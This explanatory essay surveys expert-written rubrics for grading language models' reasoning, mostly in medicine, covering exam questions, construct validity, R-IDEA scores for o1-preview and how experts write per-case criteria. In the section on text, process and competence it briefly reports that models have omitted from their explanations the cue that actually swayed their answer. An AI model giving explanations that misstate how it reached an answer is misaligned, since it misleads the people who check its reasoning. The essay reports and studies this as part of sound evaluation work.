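# Expert-written rubrics for judging whether a language model reasons like a skilled practitioner

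## Why the reasoning is scored as well as the answer

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to respond to written requests. Doctors, lawyers, financiers and philosophers test these models on cases from their own fields to see how close the output comes to a skilled practitioner's work. Many of these experts write a rubric, or scoring guide, that covers how the response reaches its conclusion as well as the conclusion itself. Some rubrics list criteria that a response either meets or does not meet, such as "advises a chest scan". Others use rating scales for quality, often from 1 to 5, that work for any case. The grader, who applies the rubric, may be a human expert or a second language model. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from medicine.

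### One diagnosis, two routes

Graduating doctors in Spain take the MIR, a residency exam that determines which specialist training posts they get. A question from the 2015 exam describes a former smoker with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease who has newly developed digital clubbing, a swelling of the fingertips. Candidates had to choose the most plausible cause. The correct option in the answer key is lung carcinoma, and one of the wrong options is pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs.

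Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, put this question to MedGemma-27B, a medical model small enough to run on a hospital's own hardware. The model chose lung carcinoma. It rejected fibrosis on the false claim that fibrosis "is not usually associated with digital clubbing", when fibrosis is a classic cause. A physician who had published a commentary on the question gave a better reason for rejecting the other options, which was that they can also cause clubbing, but not so suddenly.

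Another response might choose carcinoma for the physician's reason. It would earn the same three points as MedGemma's, because the MIR gives three points for any correct answer. The difference in reasoning would matter for a later patient, such as a breathless non-smoker whose clubbing developed over years. A doctor should think of fibrosis early in that case, but MedGemma's stated rule counts against that diagnosis. A criterion such as "cites the recent onset of the clubbing" would give the two responses different marks.

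The same researchers asked four models of 8 to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size) for a one-sentence reason on every option. A larger model then compared those reasons with physicians' commentaries on 108 questions. The share of correct answers that rejected at least one wrong option for an unsound reason ranged from 13% for Gemma-3-27B to 38% for Qwen3-8B, with MedGemma at 15%. The models' confidence was no lower on these answers than on the soundly argued ones, so it did not help identify the flawed reasoning.

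These percentages are rough because no physician checked the grading, and the automated grader misread at least one reason that negated a negatively worded option, an error that inflates the percentages. Larger models that work through a problem before answering may well do better. Asking for reasons also changed the answers. Gemma-3-27B got 77% of the questions right when it only had to name an option, and 62% when it had to justify each one.

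An answer key also gives no credit for partly correct reasoning that leads to a wrong answer. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, describe such a case from their comparison of models' reasoning with step-by-step rationales from experts.

A final answer can also hide weakness at an earlier stage of the work. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models on 29 cases, revealing each patient's findings in stages. The models did best on the final diagnosis and worst on the differential diagnosis, the ranked list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings. Failure rates on the differential often exceeded 80%, but strict scoring inflated them, since the questions asked for every applicable option and anything short of a fully correct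 selection counted as a failure. The researchers' regression put the accuracy gap between the two stages at about 21 percentage points, which is still large. They left the models' optional reasoning settings off, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026), however, scores for reasoning closely tracked scores for diagnosis. The study ran ten models on 300 real cases from a public hospital in Johannesburg. A jury of three language models scored each diagnosis and each piece of clinical reasoning from 1 to 5, using the conclusions of specialist panels as the reference. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect, and never differed by three points or more. If this held everywhere, scoring the reasoning would add little to scoring the diagnosis.

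Part of that correlation probably comes from the scoring method. Reasoning earned a high mark only if it closely matched the panel's, which an argument for a different diagnosis can hardly do. The task format also matters, because the Johannesburg models had to name a diagnosis without being given options, which makes a lucky guess much less likely than on a four-option exam. So the Spanish and South African results can both be right, and the value of scoring the reasoning would then depend on how easily a poor argument can lead to a correct answer.

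### What an exam mark predicts

These scores are useful only if they have both reliability and construct validity. Reliability is the extent to which different graders, or the same grader on different days, give the same response the same score. A common measure of it is kappa (κ), the agreement between two graders after correcting for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what its makers claim it measures. A test can be reliable without being valid, because graders may agree perfectly while marking the wrong thing. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions for models), warns that when construct validity is low, a high score "may be irrelevant or even misleading".

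Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, put one popular benchmark to the test. MedQA consists of multiple-choice questions from the United States medical licensing examination. The researchers matched each question to ten physicians' notes on real patients at a large academic medical centre, choosing notes in which the drug or diagnosis that answered the exam question appeared in the doctor's assessment and plan. Then they measured how often each model got the real cases right. They also calculated a conditional accuracy, α:

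α = P(correct on the real case | correct on the matching exam question)

If exam success carried over fully to patients, α would be close to 100%.

| Model | Accuracy on MedQA | Accuracy on patient notes | α |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% |
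| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% |

As the last two columns show, GPT-4 was right on 28% of the real cases overall and on 29% of those whose exam question it had answered correctly, so getting an exam question right barely predicted whether it would be right about the matching patient. Llama 3 rose from 48% to 56% on the same comparison, and Orpomed had the largest gain, at 14 points. The models also rank differently on the two tests. GPT-4 beat Llama 3 by 17 points on the exam but trailed it by 20 on the real cases. Across all seven models, the rank correlation between the two tests is about zero, though seven is a small sample.

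Alaa and colleagues present this as a proof of concept, and the direction of the result is more trustworthy than the exact numbers. GPT-4 often gave no response on the patient notes, which makes its 28% hard to interpret. Matching exam questions to patients by a shared answer is also crude. The exam questions are multiple choice and leave out the irrelevant detail that fills real notes. All seven models are now old.

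A further limit is that the experiment compared only answers. It gives a reason to distrust exam marks, but it does not show that marks for reasoning would predict performance on patients any better, so advocates of rubrics need separate evidence for that.

### A quality without an agreed definition

Construct validity requires a defined construct, and medicine has long lacked an agreed definition of clinical reasoning. Gruppen (2016), in *Clinical Reasoning*, observed that the field has no generally accepted definition and that many articles on the subject never offer one.

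A team of specialists in medical education found that its members defined clinical reasoning differently while they were reviewing the literature on it. *Mapping clinical reasoning literature across the health professions* (Young, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) describes how six pairs of reviewers each read seven papers and decided which ones belonged in the review. Agreement within the pairs ranged from 14% to 71%, or from one paper in seven to five. The team stopped work, and each member wrote down a personal definition of clinical reasoning. *Drawing boundaries* (Young, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) reports that these definitions differed. The team suggested that researchers were working with different "boundary conditions", meaning assumptions about where a theory should hold, and asked authors to state theirs. When the team later read all 625 papers, it found that 37% used the term "clinical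 reasoning" and counted 110 other terms for the same idea. Some of those terms name a skill, others a process, and others an outcome such as a correct diagnosis. Papers that reported an assessment tended to use the language of performance and outcome.

In *Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions*, Gordon, Rencic and colleagues (2022) treat clinical reasoning as a construct with several components, including data gathering. They also note a newer view of diagnosis as the joint work of professionals, patients and families, which a rubric for one written response can hardly capture. Rubric writers have to choose what to include, and careful writers may choose differently.

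In *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) explicitly define clinical reasoning as a process of combining and updating information from different times and sources. The reasoner does this to form, revise and justify a picture of the patient's problem, and to reach defensible decisions about tests and treatment. The definition fits reasoning from written records, where a later entry may overrule an earlier one, but it leaves out whatever a doctor learns at the bedside. Using this definition, they reviewed the existing rubrics and benchmarks against six overlapping dimensions, which they call provisional.

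Problem representation is a short statement of what matters in a case, from which a clinician forms hypotheses. For the Spanish patient it might read "ex-smoker with lung disease and clubbing of recent onset", where the word "recent" provides much of the diagnostic information. Medical educators already score problem representation in trainees' notes and presentations with instruments called IDEA, Revised-IDEA and ART, which cover it fairly well. It is not yet clear whether these instruments work equally well on a model's output.

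Existing benchmarks also cover differential and management reasoning reasonably well, meaning how a clinician ranks possible conditions and chooses what to do next. For HealthBench, physicians wrote weighted criteria for health conversations, where a weight is the number of points a criterion adds or subtracts. MedR-Bench supplies reference reasoning for 1,453 cases, and ER-Reason draws on emergency department records. Jiang and colleagues caution against relying on the benchmarks' labels, because HealthBench mostly judges the quality of an answer and MedR-Bench mostly checks how well a rationale corresponds to a reference text.

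Synthesis of information over time is less well covered. TIMER-Eval includes questions that require information from several dates in a patient's record, but it does not test whether a model recognises that a later entry replaces an earlier one, such as when a biopsy overturns a provisional diagnosis.

Counterfactual reasoning means working out what would follow if a decisive finding were different. If the Spanish patient's fingers had looked that way for twenty years, carcinoma should be considered less likely. MamaBench tests this kind of reasoning, but only in maternal and child health, using 217 pairs of short case histories in which changing one detail changes the correct diagnosis.

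Calibrated uncertainty means confidence in proportion to the evidence. Jiang and colleagues cite a test on 1,200 clinical documents in which models preserved the original degree of diagnostic uncertainty less than half the time. The models made some "possible" findings definite and some definite ones vague. The review found no rubric for uncertainty that should change as a patient's record grows.

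Existing instruments barely assess faithfulness, which is how accurately the stated reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer. The review found only one clinical study that tested faithfulness by removing reasoning steps, and that study used multiple-choice questions.

No instrument in the review covers all six dimensions. One person did the screening and didn't keep a complete search log, so the review may have missed some tools. Its verdicts also depend on its definition of clinical reasoning, so an instrument that looks weak on these six dimensions may still work well for someone who uses a different definition.

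### Text, process and competence

People who talk about a model's "reasoning" may mean a text, a process inside the model, or competence at work.

A grader can read a model's response or its reasoning trace, the text the model writes before its final response. Jiang and colleagues call the reasoning in this text "expressed reasoning", and a rubric scores it directly. In a companion paper, *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026), they propose rating scales for it. On their scale for the validity of reasoning steps, level 3 describes a mostly defensible argument with one or two questionable inferences that don't undermine the main conclusion. MedGemma's response on clubbing would probably score about 3, despite its correct diagnosis. Nobody has yet tested the scales' reliability or validity.

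The process inside the model is harder to determine. MedGemma's false statement about fibrosis may have contributed to its choice of carcinoma. Or the model may have chosen carcinoma because smoking, clubbing and cancer so often occur together in medical text, and then produced a reason for rejecting fibrosis because the prompt required one. The response is consistent with either account. Teachers who mark a trainee's note usually assume it is a sincere report of the trainee's thinking. That assumption is much less safe with models, since experiments have shown models omitting from their explanations the cue that swayed the answer.

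Competence at work is the ability to handle whatever cases come up, with incomplete records and consequences for patients. Evidence of that competence has to come from outside the rubric, such as from clinical trials or performance on real patient notes like those Alaa and colleagues used. Jiang and colleagues therefore treat a rubric score as a judgement about one response to one case under stated conditions.

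## Rating scales taken from the training of doctors

Medical teachers cannot observe a trainee's reasoning directly, so they usually grade what the trainee writes or says about a patient. Researchers who test language models have borrowed several of these teachers' scales, partly because scores for human doctors already exist. On one scale, a model from 2024 earned almost perfect marks, well ahead of experienced physicians, though how impressive that is depends on what the scale measures.

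### Scoring an admission note

A doctor who admits a patient to hospital writes a note that includes an assessment of what is probably wrong and why. IDEA, a 15-item form from 2015, is for grading medical students' admission notes. The letters stand for interpretive summary (in effect, a problem representation), differential diagnosis, explanation of the leading diagnosis, and alternatives.

IDEA's developers measured its reliability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which here means the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the notes. With 22 trained graders, the ICC was 0.53 for reporting skills, 0.63 for decision-making and 0.64 for diagnostic reasoning, so more than a third of the variation in each score came from something else, such as how strict each grader was. The developers recommended IDEA for feedback and lower-stakes marks but advised against using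 it for high-stakes decisions.

One weakness of IDEA was that it did not describe what a note had to contain to earn each mark. Schaye, Miller and colleagues (2022) added these descriptions in *Development of a Clinical Reasoning Documentation Assessment Tool*. Four physicians in New York graded 90 notes over three rounds, discussed the ones they disagreed on, and reworded the scale each time. The result, Revised-IDEA or R-IDEA, runs from 0 to 10, and graders score notes mostly by counting things.

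Here is a short invented note about a woman who may have a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs:

> A 58-year-old woman who had a knee replacement three weeks ago has been short of breath since yesterday. Pulmonary embolism is most likely, given her swollen left calf and heart rate of 118. Pneumonia is less likely because she has no fever. Heart failure is the least likely.

| Part of R-IDEA | What earns points | Invented note | Average trainee note |
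| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretive summary (0–4) | One point each for key risk factors, main complaint, time course, and clinical terms that condense the details | 3 | 3.37 |
| Differential diagnosis (0–2) | 1 if the list or its ranking is only implied, 2 if both are explicit | 2 | 0.99 |
| Explanation of leading diagnosis (0–2) | 1 for one objective finding, 2 for two or more | 2 | 0.88 |
| Alternatives explained (0–2) | The same, for at least one alternative | 1 | 0.49 |
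| Total (0–10) | | 8 | 5.75 |

The summary gets a point for the knee replacement, one for the shortness of breath and one for "since yesterday". It doesn't get the fourth because it lacks a condensing term, such as "acute". The note names three conditions and ranks them, which earns both points for the differential. It also earns both points for explaining the leading diagnosis, because it cites the calf and the heart rate. It gives only one finding against pneumonia, the lack of fever, so that part gets one point. It would have got two if the writer had added that the lungs sounded clear.

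The averages come from 252 notes by 30 doctors in specialist training. The physicians set 6 as the threshold for a high-quality note, and 53% of the notes reached it. Three of the physicians graded the same 50 notes with an ICC of 0.84, far higher than IDEA's. They had helped write the scale, so new graders may agree less, although other teachers found it easy to use after a 15-minute introduction.

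R-IDEA is reliable, but it doesn't measure whether the reasoning is accurate. Schaye and colleagues did not have the patients' full charts, so they graded only whether a note demonstrated reasoning. They expected a supervisor who knew the patient to judge accuracy as well. If the woman's calf was in fact normal, the invented note would still score 8. R-IDEA also has no points for management, so the note loses none for omitting a scan and treatment for a possibly fatal clot.

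The Assessment of Reasoning Tool, or ART, covers more of the diagnostic process. Nine medical educators developed it for grading spoken case presentations and published it in 2018. It has five domains: gathering information to test hypotheses, problem representation, a ranked differential, the choice of tests, and metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking). Metacognition has two levels, and the other domains have three (minimal, partial and complete). The educators dropped a planned domain on selecting the right mental picture of a disease, because a teacher cannot hear that step in a presentation. They added an overall rating after several teachers suggested that a general impression might include what the separate domains left out.

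Researchers later turned ART into 15 items scored from 1 to 5, and 152 teachers used them to grade videos of trainees. Items within each domain gave consistent results. Agreement between graders was weaker, and Jiang and colleagues describe it as only fair to good, even among trained examiners.

### Six experiments with o1

The best-known use of these scales on a model began as a preprint. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview. The journal *Science* published the final version in April 2026 as *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), with some revised figures and without the word "superhuman". OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and the full o1 that December, so the results are for models that are now two years old.

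The first experiment used 143 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Two attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors) graded the model's lists of possible diagnoses with the Bond score, a 2012 scale for an older generation of diagnostic software. A list scores 5 if it contains the exact diagnosis and 4 if it contains something very close. Looser matches score lower, and a list with nothing close scores 0.

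The position of the correct diagnosis on the list does not affect the score. For a patient with an *Erysipelothrix* skin infection, o1-preview ranked anthrax first and the correct infection third, and still scored 5. Across all 143 cases, the correct diagnosis was on the list 78% of the time and at the top 52% of the time. On 70 cases that GPT-4, OpenAI's model from 2023, had also attempted, o1-preview scored 4 or 5 on 89% and GPT-4 on 73%. o1-preview did slightly worse on cases published after its training data ended (74%, against 80% for earlier cases), but the difference was not statistically significant, so memorised answers probably explain little of the result.

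These scores look very different from the high failure rates on the differential that Rao and colleagues reported in 2026. Their strict scoring required a complete selection, while the Bond score requires only one good entry on the list. The cases and models also differed, but the scoring rule alone could account for much of the gap.

The same two physicians graded o1-preview's plans for further tests and judged 87.5% of them correct. They agreed on 87% of the plans, yet κ was only 0.26. When nearly every response deserves the top mark, graders will often agree by chance, and κ discounts such agreement.

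Three further experiments compared the model with doctors who had already done the same cases in earlier studies:

| Task and measure | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Physicians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virtual patients, perfect R-IDEA scores | 78 of 80 | 47 of 80 | Attending physicians 28 of 80; residents 16 of 72 |
| Management cases, median score | 89% | 42% | 41% with GPT-4; 34% without |
| Unpublished diagnostic cases, median score | 97% | 92% | 76% with GPT-4; 74% without |

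The virtual patients came from NEJM Healer, a teaching programme that presents each case in four stages, from the patient's arrival to the test results. Twenty cases therefore gave 80 responses. Two attending physicians graded the responses on R-IDEA, with an agreement of κ = 0.89, and a third settled the one disagreement.

The management cases required deciding what to do next for five patients. In the earlier study, 25 physicians had developed the cases and their scoring rubrics by consensus. Two physicians used those rubrics to score o1-preview's responses, with agreement of κ = 0.71. In the statistical analysis, o1-preview scored 48 percentage points higher than doctors who had the internet and medical reference works but not GPT-4. That difference is hard to attribute to chance, even with only five cases.

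The six diagnostic cases came from a 1994 study of diagnostic software, and researchers have kept them unpublished so that no model could memorise them. Graders gave points for the possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The model's lead over physicians on these cases was not statistically significant, although Brodeur and colleagues write in their abstract that the model outperformed physicians in all experiments. The graders also agreed with each other less here (κ = 0.42).

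In a fifth experiment, Brodeur and colleagues had o1-preview estimate the probability of a disease before and after a test result, and compared its estimates with ranges from the medical literature. The model did about as well as GPT-4 overall, and its estimates varied less than those of 553 practitioners. Its accuracy depended heavily on the case. After a positive heart test, the reference range was 2–11%. In the preprint, the model's median estimate was 11%, and the practitioners' was 70%. But in a case about urinary tract infection, the range after a positive test was 0–8%, while the model's median estimate was 90% and the practitioners' was 80%.

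### The emergency department comparison

The sixth experiment used real records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The team randomly selected patients who had come to the emergency department over two weeks and then been admitted. The final analysis included 76 of them. Two attending physicians and two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o, each proposed up to five diagnoses at three points: triage, the emergency physician's assessment and admission. Two other attending physicians read the full records, including follow-up visits, to establish each patient's actual diagnosis, then gave every list a Bond score.

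These graders did not know who had written each list. Doctors and models write differently, so the team used software to extract the diagnoses from each response, spell out the abbreviations and produce a plain ranked list. An emergency physician compared 100 of these lists with the original responses and found one error. When asked whether a list came from a person or a model, one grader answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%.

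| Lists with the exact or a very close diagnosis | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The percentages correspond to a lead over the better physician of nine patients at triage and two at admission. The graders gave identical scores to only 54% of the lists (κ = 0.51), so I would not read much into the two-patient lead.

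The comparison was also narrower than some headlines suggested. Both physicians were internists working from the same written records as the model, and neither saw a patient. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, the computer scientist Gustavo Carneiro objected to a press release that spoke of "emergency room decisions", because the task was to give a second opinion on the diagnosis, without making real-time decisions or managing patients. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept for much the same reason.

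The disguise also removed the reasoning, so graders saw only a list of diagnoses. The best-controlled experiment of the six therefore supports a claim about diagnostic accuracy but does not show how well o1 justified its diagnoses. The evidence on that comes mainly from R-IDEA.

### What 78 out of 80 means

A score this close to the maximum shows a ceiling effect. A better model than o1-preview could gain at most two more perfect scores, so R-IDEA can hardly measure any progress since 2024 or distinguish between two strong models. The high κ is also less reassuring than it looks because, with 78 perfect scores and one disagreement, it depends on how the graders scored two or three responses.

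Counting perfect scores also exaggerates differences, because a doctor who earned 9 points counts the same as one who earned 3. The doctors' scores came from an earlier study, and the new graders scored only o1-preview's responses. If the new graders were a little more generous than the earlier ones, the model's lead would grow.

A bigger problem is that R-IDEA rewards what people write down. Trainees in New York averaged only 0.49 out of 2 for explaining alternatives, and Schaye and colleagues thought this was probably because they spent less time on that part of the note, not because they lacked a separate skill. An attending physician may rule out pneumonia in seconds and never mention it, whereas a model can easily write out every alternative. The prompt also asked o1-preview for a problem representation, a prioritised differential and a justification, which R-IDEA scores. But the prompt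 can't fully explain o1-preview's results, since GPT-4 got only 47 perfect scores with a similar one.

Other results from the study suggest that a model can produce a perfect write-up and still perform only ordinarily on something more important. For the first stage of the virtual cases, the researchers counted "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous conditions that a doctor should always consider. The model's lists included a median of 92% of them, which was not significantly more than the lists from GPT-4, the attending physicians or even the residents. With only 18 usable cases, the test could have missed a modest advantage, but any difference was far smaller than the gap in R-IDEA scores. R-IDEA also cannot penalise a wildly wrong probability, such as the 90% estimate for the urinary tract infection.

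R-IDEA still appears to track skill to some extent, since attending physicians earned perfect scores more often than residents (35% against 22%). Colleagues can also check an argument more easily when it is written out. A low score would be a good reason to worry about a model, but a perfect score doesn't show that the stated facts are true or that the conclusion follows from them. The same limit applies to perfect scores on the oncology reasoning traces that other researchers have since graded with R-IDEA.

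### Scales made for model output

Two rubrics from 2026 are meant to separate sound reasoning from a good write-up. In *CLExEval* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026), experts score seven dimensions from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25: diagnostic precision, differential reasoning, use of evidence, depth of justification, completeness without overload, clinical plausibility, and communication. A fluent response with the wrong diagnosis can therefore score 1 for communication and 0 for diagnostic precision.

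The team took 40 rare cases and made five versions of each. The first was the full text, the second left out the name of the diagnosis, and the other three removed more and more of the important clues. Two small models, OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4o-mini and the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, attempted all 200 versions. Two licensed physicians and two senior medical interns graded the anonymised responses, with two of them grading each response. The grading took about 1,000 hours and produced 5,600 scores, with an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.80.

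GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.94 for communication but 0.71 for diagnostic precision. In the versions with the fewest clues, its communication score was still 0.88, but its precision fell to 0.45. Its score for depth of justification never dropped below 0.5, even when the diagnosis was wrong. HuatuoGPT's justifications got visibly worse when it struggled with the diagnosis, which arguably makes its errors easier for a reader to catch. A model can therefore communicate well while diagnosing poorly, and a scale that combined the two into one score would hide this.

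Some of the other findings are harder to interpret. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 95% on the full text to 32.5% on the sparsest version, but the full text included the diagnosis. The study also had no comparison group of doctors, so it's unclear how many cases anyone could solve from the sparsest version. On differential reasoning, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.88 and HuatuoGPT scored 0.55, but only GPT-4o-mini was given a worked example and told to act as a senior diagnostician.

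In 69% of GPT-4o-mini's wrong answers, the correct diagnosis appeared in the reasoning section that the prompt asked for. Ajmal M. and colleagues treat this as a mismatch between reasoning and output. But the prompt also asked for three to five possible diagnoses, so in many of these cases the model may have listed the right one and chosen another, as doctors also do.

The team also gave the rubric and the correct diagnoses to four automated graders. GPT-4o-mini, the strictest overall, passed 15.5% of the wrong diagnoses but 97% of the differential reasoning that the experts had failed. A rubric with detailed dimensions is evidently not enough if the grader cannot tell good reasoning from bad.

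Both models were already old when the study came out in June 2026. The researchers piloted the newer GPT-5.1-chat but excluded it because it declined to give its step-by-step reasoning and offered a short explanation instead. Any rubric for expressed reasoning will have this problem with a model that does not show most of its reasoning.

Jiang and colleagues published the other rubric in September 2026 and revised it in October. Its seven domains are factual accuracy, the reasoning process, diagnostic reasoning, reasoning about time, uncertainty, safety, and communication. Most contain several scales from 1 to 5. Graders skip any scale that the task doesn't test, such as updating beliefs when a case has no new evidence.

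Several features address gaps in R-IDEA. Suppose again that the swollen calf in the example note was fabricated. The note would still score 8 out of 10 on R-IDEA, but a plausible fabrication lowers the factual accuracy score to 2. Writing out everything is also no longer a safe way to get a high score, because a separate efficiency scale penalises repetition and irrelevance that obscure the important points, though not length itself.

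The safety rule differs most from the teaching scales. Before anyone reads the responses, the people who wrote the case list the errors that would be critical. Any response that makes one of these errors is flagged, and no other score can cancel the flag. For the woman with the suspected clot, the list might include failing to call for urgent imaging or treatment. The invented note would then be flagged despite its good R-IDEA score. A response without a flag may still contain errors that weren't on the list.

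The new rubric is much more demanding for graders than R-IDEA. Instead of counting findings, they must decide whether an inference is "clinically defensible" or an omission "materially weakens" a conclusion. Jiang and colleagues have not yet tested whether graders agree on such judgements, and the experience with ART suggests that agreement may be modest. CLExEval's ICC of 0.80 is more encouraging, but it comes from four people who had calibrated their scoring together. Some of the scales for reasoning about time describe only levels 1, 3 and 5, so a study must either define levels 2 and 4 or do without them.

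The general scales also cannot supply the medical content, so someone has to decide for each patient which findings matter, which alternative diagnoses are acceptable and which omissions are dangerous. Jiang and colleagues use a case-specific key for this, which clinicians must write before grading starts.

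## How experts write the criteria for a case

Experts in two recent projects wrote criteria for individual cases, on very different scales. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks in law and finance, with 19,356 criteria for marking the responses. The project comes from Scale AI, which sells data for training and testing models. *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models on Expert-Authored Clinical Reasoning* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) has only five medical cases and 184 criteria, but it starts from a clinician's own answer to each case, which makes it easier to see where the criteria came from.

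### Experts and cases

Scale AI checked applicants' CVs and then gave them a qualification test. Legal contributors needed a law degree, and finance contributors needed a master's degree, a chartered financial analyst qualification or at least six years of experience. Contributors wrote only on topics they knew well. The medical cases came from practising clinicians, each working in their own specialty.

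The PRBench contributors wrote questions that they or their clients might really ask, and the organisers discouraged exam-style questions. In one task, a lawyer in New Hampshire has a client who filmed a police officer after the officer searched his house without a warrant. The officer arrested him in his driveway, and he now faces a felony wiretapping charge because the video has sound. The lawyer wants the best defence strategy before trial. The right answer depends on local law, which is why the organisers encouraged contributors to hint at the location. In about 30% of tasks, the contributor first exchanged several messages with a model to build up the background.

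Ismail and colleagues used invented patients, so the cases could not have been in any model's training data. They also wanted the cases to contain conflicting evidence. In one case, an aortic aneurysm ruptures at a hospital that has no vascular surgeon, and the doctor must quickly decide whether to transfer the patient. The correct answer includes not attempting resuscitation if the patient's heart stops on the way, so a response that lists every possible intervention would be wrong.

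### From an ideal answer to criteria

Next, the clinician drafts an ideal answer and splits it into criteria. Each criterion has a weight, a justification, and a guideline source where one is relevant. The five medical rubrics have 25 to 62 criteria, and PRBench rubrics have 10 to 30. For PRBench, Akyürek and colleagues do not mention drafting an ideal answer as a separate step. Their contributors wrote criteria that together should cover everything in a perfect response.

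Splitting an answer into criteria is hard when the answer contains reasoning. In one medical case, a patient with worsening heart failure develops digoxin toxicity (poisoning by a heart drug) overnight. The heart releases the hormone BNP under strain, often because the body is retaining too much fluid. The patient's BNP has fallen from 1240 to 680, which is evidence against ongoing fluid overload. All three models that Ismail and colleagues tested missed this inference and kept the diagnosis from admission.

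The simplest criterion would be "mentions the BNP value". But a response could meet it by citing the value of 680 as proof of fluid overload, which is the opposite of what the clinician meant. A stricter version, "states that the BNP has fallen", tests whether the model compared two results, but not whether it drew any conclusion from them. The criterion has to include the inference itself: "uses the fall in BNP from 1240 to 680 as evidence against continuing fluid overload". Four invented responses show the difference:

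| Invented response | Mentions BNP | States that BNP has fallen | Uses the fall as evidence against overload |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "BNP is 680, so the patient is still overloaded. Increase the diuretic." | Met | Not met | Not met |
| "BNP has fallen from 1240 to 680. Increase the diuretic to treat the overload." | Met | Met | Not met |
| "BNP has fallen from 1240 to 680, so continuing overload is unlikely." | Met | Met | Met |
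| "The lungs are clear and the patient has lost weight, so continuing overload is unlikely." | Not met | Not met | Not met |

Only the last criterion separates the second response from the third. The clinician could also add a criterion with a negative weight, such as "recommends more diuretic for continuing fluid overload", to test whether the model acts on the inference.

Splitting the inference into "states that BNP has fallen" and "states that continuing overload is unlikely" would be a mistake, because a response could meet both criteria without connecting them. It could list the BNP results in one paragraph and doubt the overload for an unrelated reason in another.

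The fourth response reaches the right conclusion using other findings but fails all three criteria. Whether that is fair depends on what the clinician wants to test.

### Six rules for a criterion

Akyürek and colleagues gave their contributors a set of design rules, and Ismail and colleagues use several of the same ones. A criterion should be correct, atomic (about one thing only), objective and self-contained. The criteria for a case should not overlap, and together they should be exhaustive. The table shows how the BNP criterion could break each rule.

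| Rule | Version that breaks it | What goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | "States that a BNP of 680 rules out fluid overload" | The value is still well above normal, so the criterion rewards an error |
| Atomic | "Uses the fall in BNP as evidence against overload and requests a digoxin level" | A grader cannot fairly mark a response that does only one of these |
| Non-overlapping | A second criterion: "recognises that the BNP trend does not fit continuing overload" | One omission costs points twice |
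| Exhaustive | The rubric has no criterion about the BNP trend | A response can miss the inference and lose nothing |
| Objective | "Interprets the BNP trend sensibly" | Graders may disagree about what is sensible |
| Self-contained | "Interprets the BNP trend as the ideal answer does" | A grader who has only the rubric cannot mark it |

Even carefully reviewed rubrics break these rules. In the sample rubric for the New Hampshire case, one criterion is about whether the officer could expect privacy in the driveway, another covers the home, and a third covers both. The legal wording differs a little, but a response that ignores privacy fails all three. In the sample rubric for a finance task, one criterion requires "all 4" of a list of steps for a bank running short of cash. A response with three of the steps gets the same mark on that criterion as a response with none.

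The rules can also conflict. Making a criterion objective often means putting a number in it, and the number may be arbitrary. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a criterion for a question about whether social media has done more good than harm. The first draft was "Did it talk about different stuff like politics?" The second required the response to identify "a few key areas", and the final one required at least five areas of society, with examples. Graders can apply the final version much more consistently, but an excellent analysis of four areas would fail it.

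### Review and trial grading

In PRBench, a second expert reviewed and edited each task and sent comments to the first. Software then checked whether the criteria were objective, self-contained and easy to grade, and people inspected a random sample of tasks. Finally, experts who had not written the task marked "agree" or "disagree" for each criterion, based on whether it was accurate, relevant and well constructed. They agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. Rubrics averaged nearly 18 criteria, so about one per rubric was disputed on average.

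The 93.9% is reassuring about the criteria on the list, but it is little evidence about what the list leaves out. Accepting a reasonable criterion is also much easier than thinking of it independently, so two experts could approve each other's rubrics and still have written quite different ones for the same case. The second clinician in the medical project had a broader task that included looking for missing criteria and checking the weights. Ismail and colleagues say this review turns one expert's opinion into "specialty consensus", but that term overstates agreement between two people.

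*ResearchRubrics* used three people for each task. The first wrote the question and criteria, the second returned them for revision until they were acceptable, and the third made final changes. The benchmark has 101 tasks and 2,593 criteria and took more than 2,800 hours of work, over an hour per criterion. Its "experts" were people with a strong scientific or technical background who were good at designing tasks, not specialists in each topic. That may be enough for a question about social media, but I would not expect it to be enough for one about digoxin toxicity.

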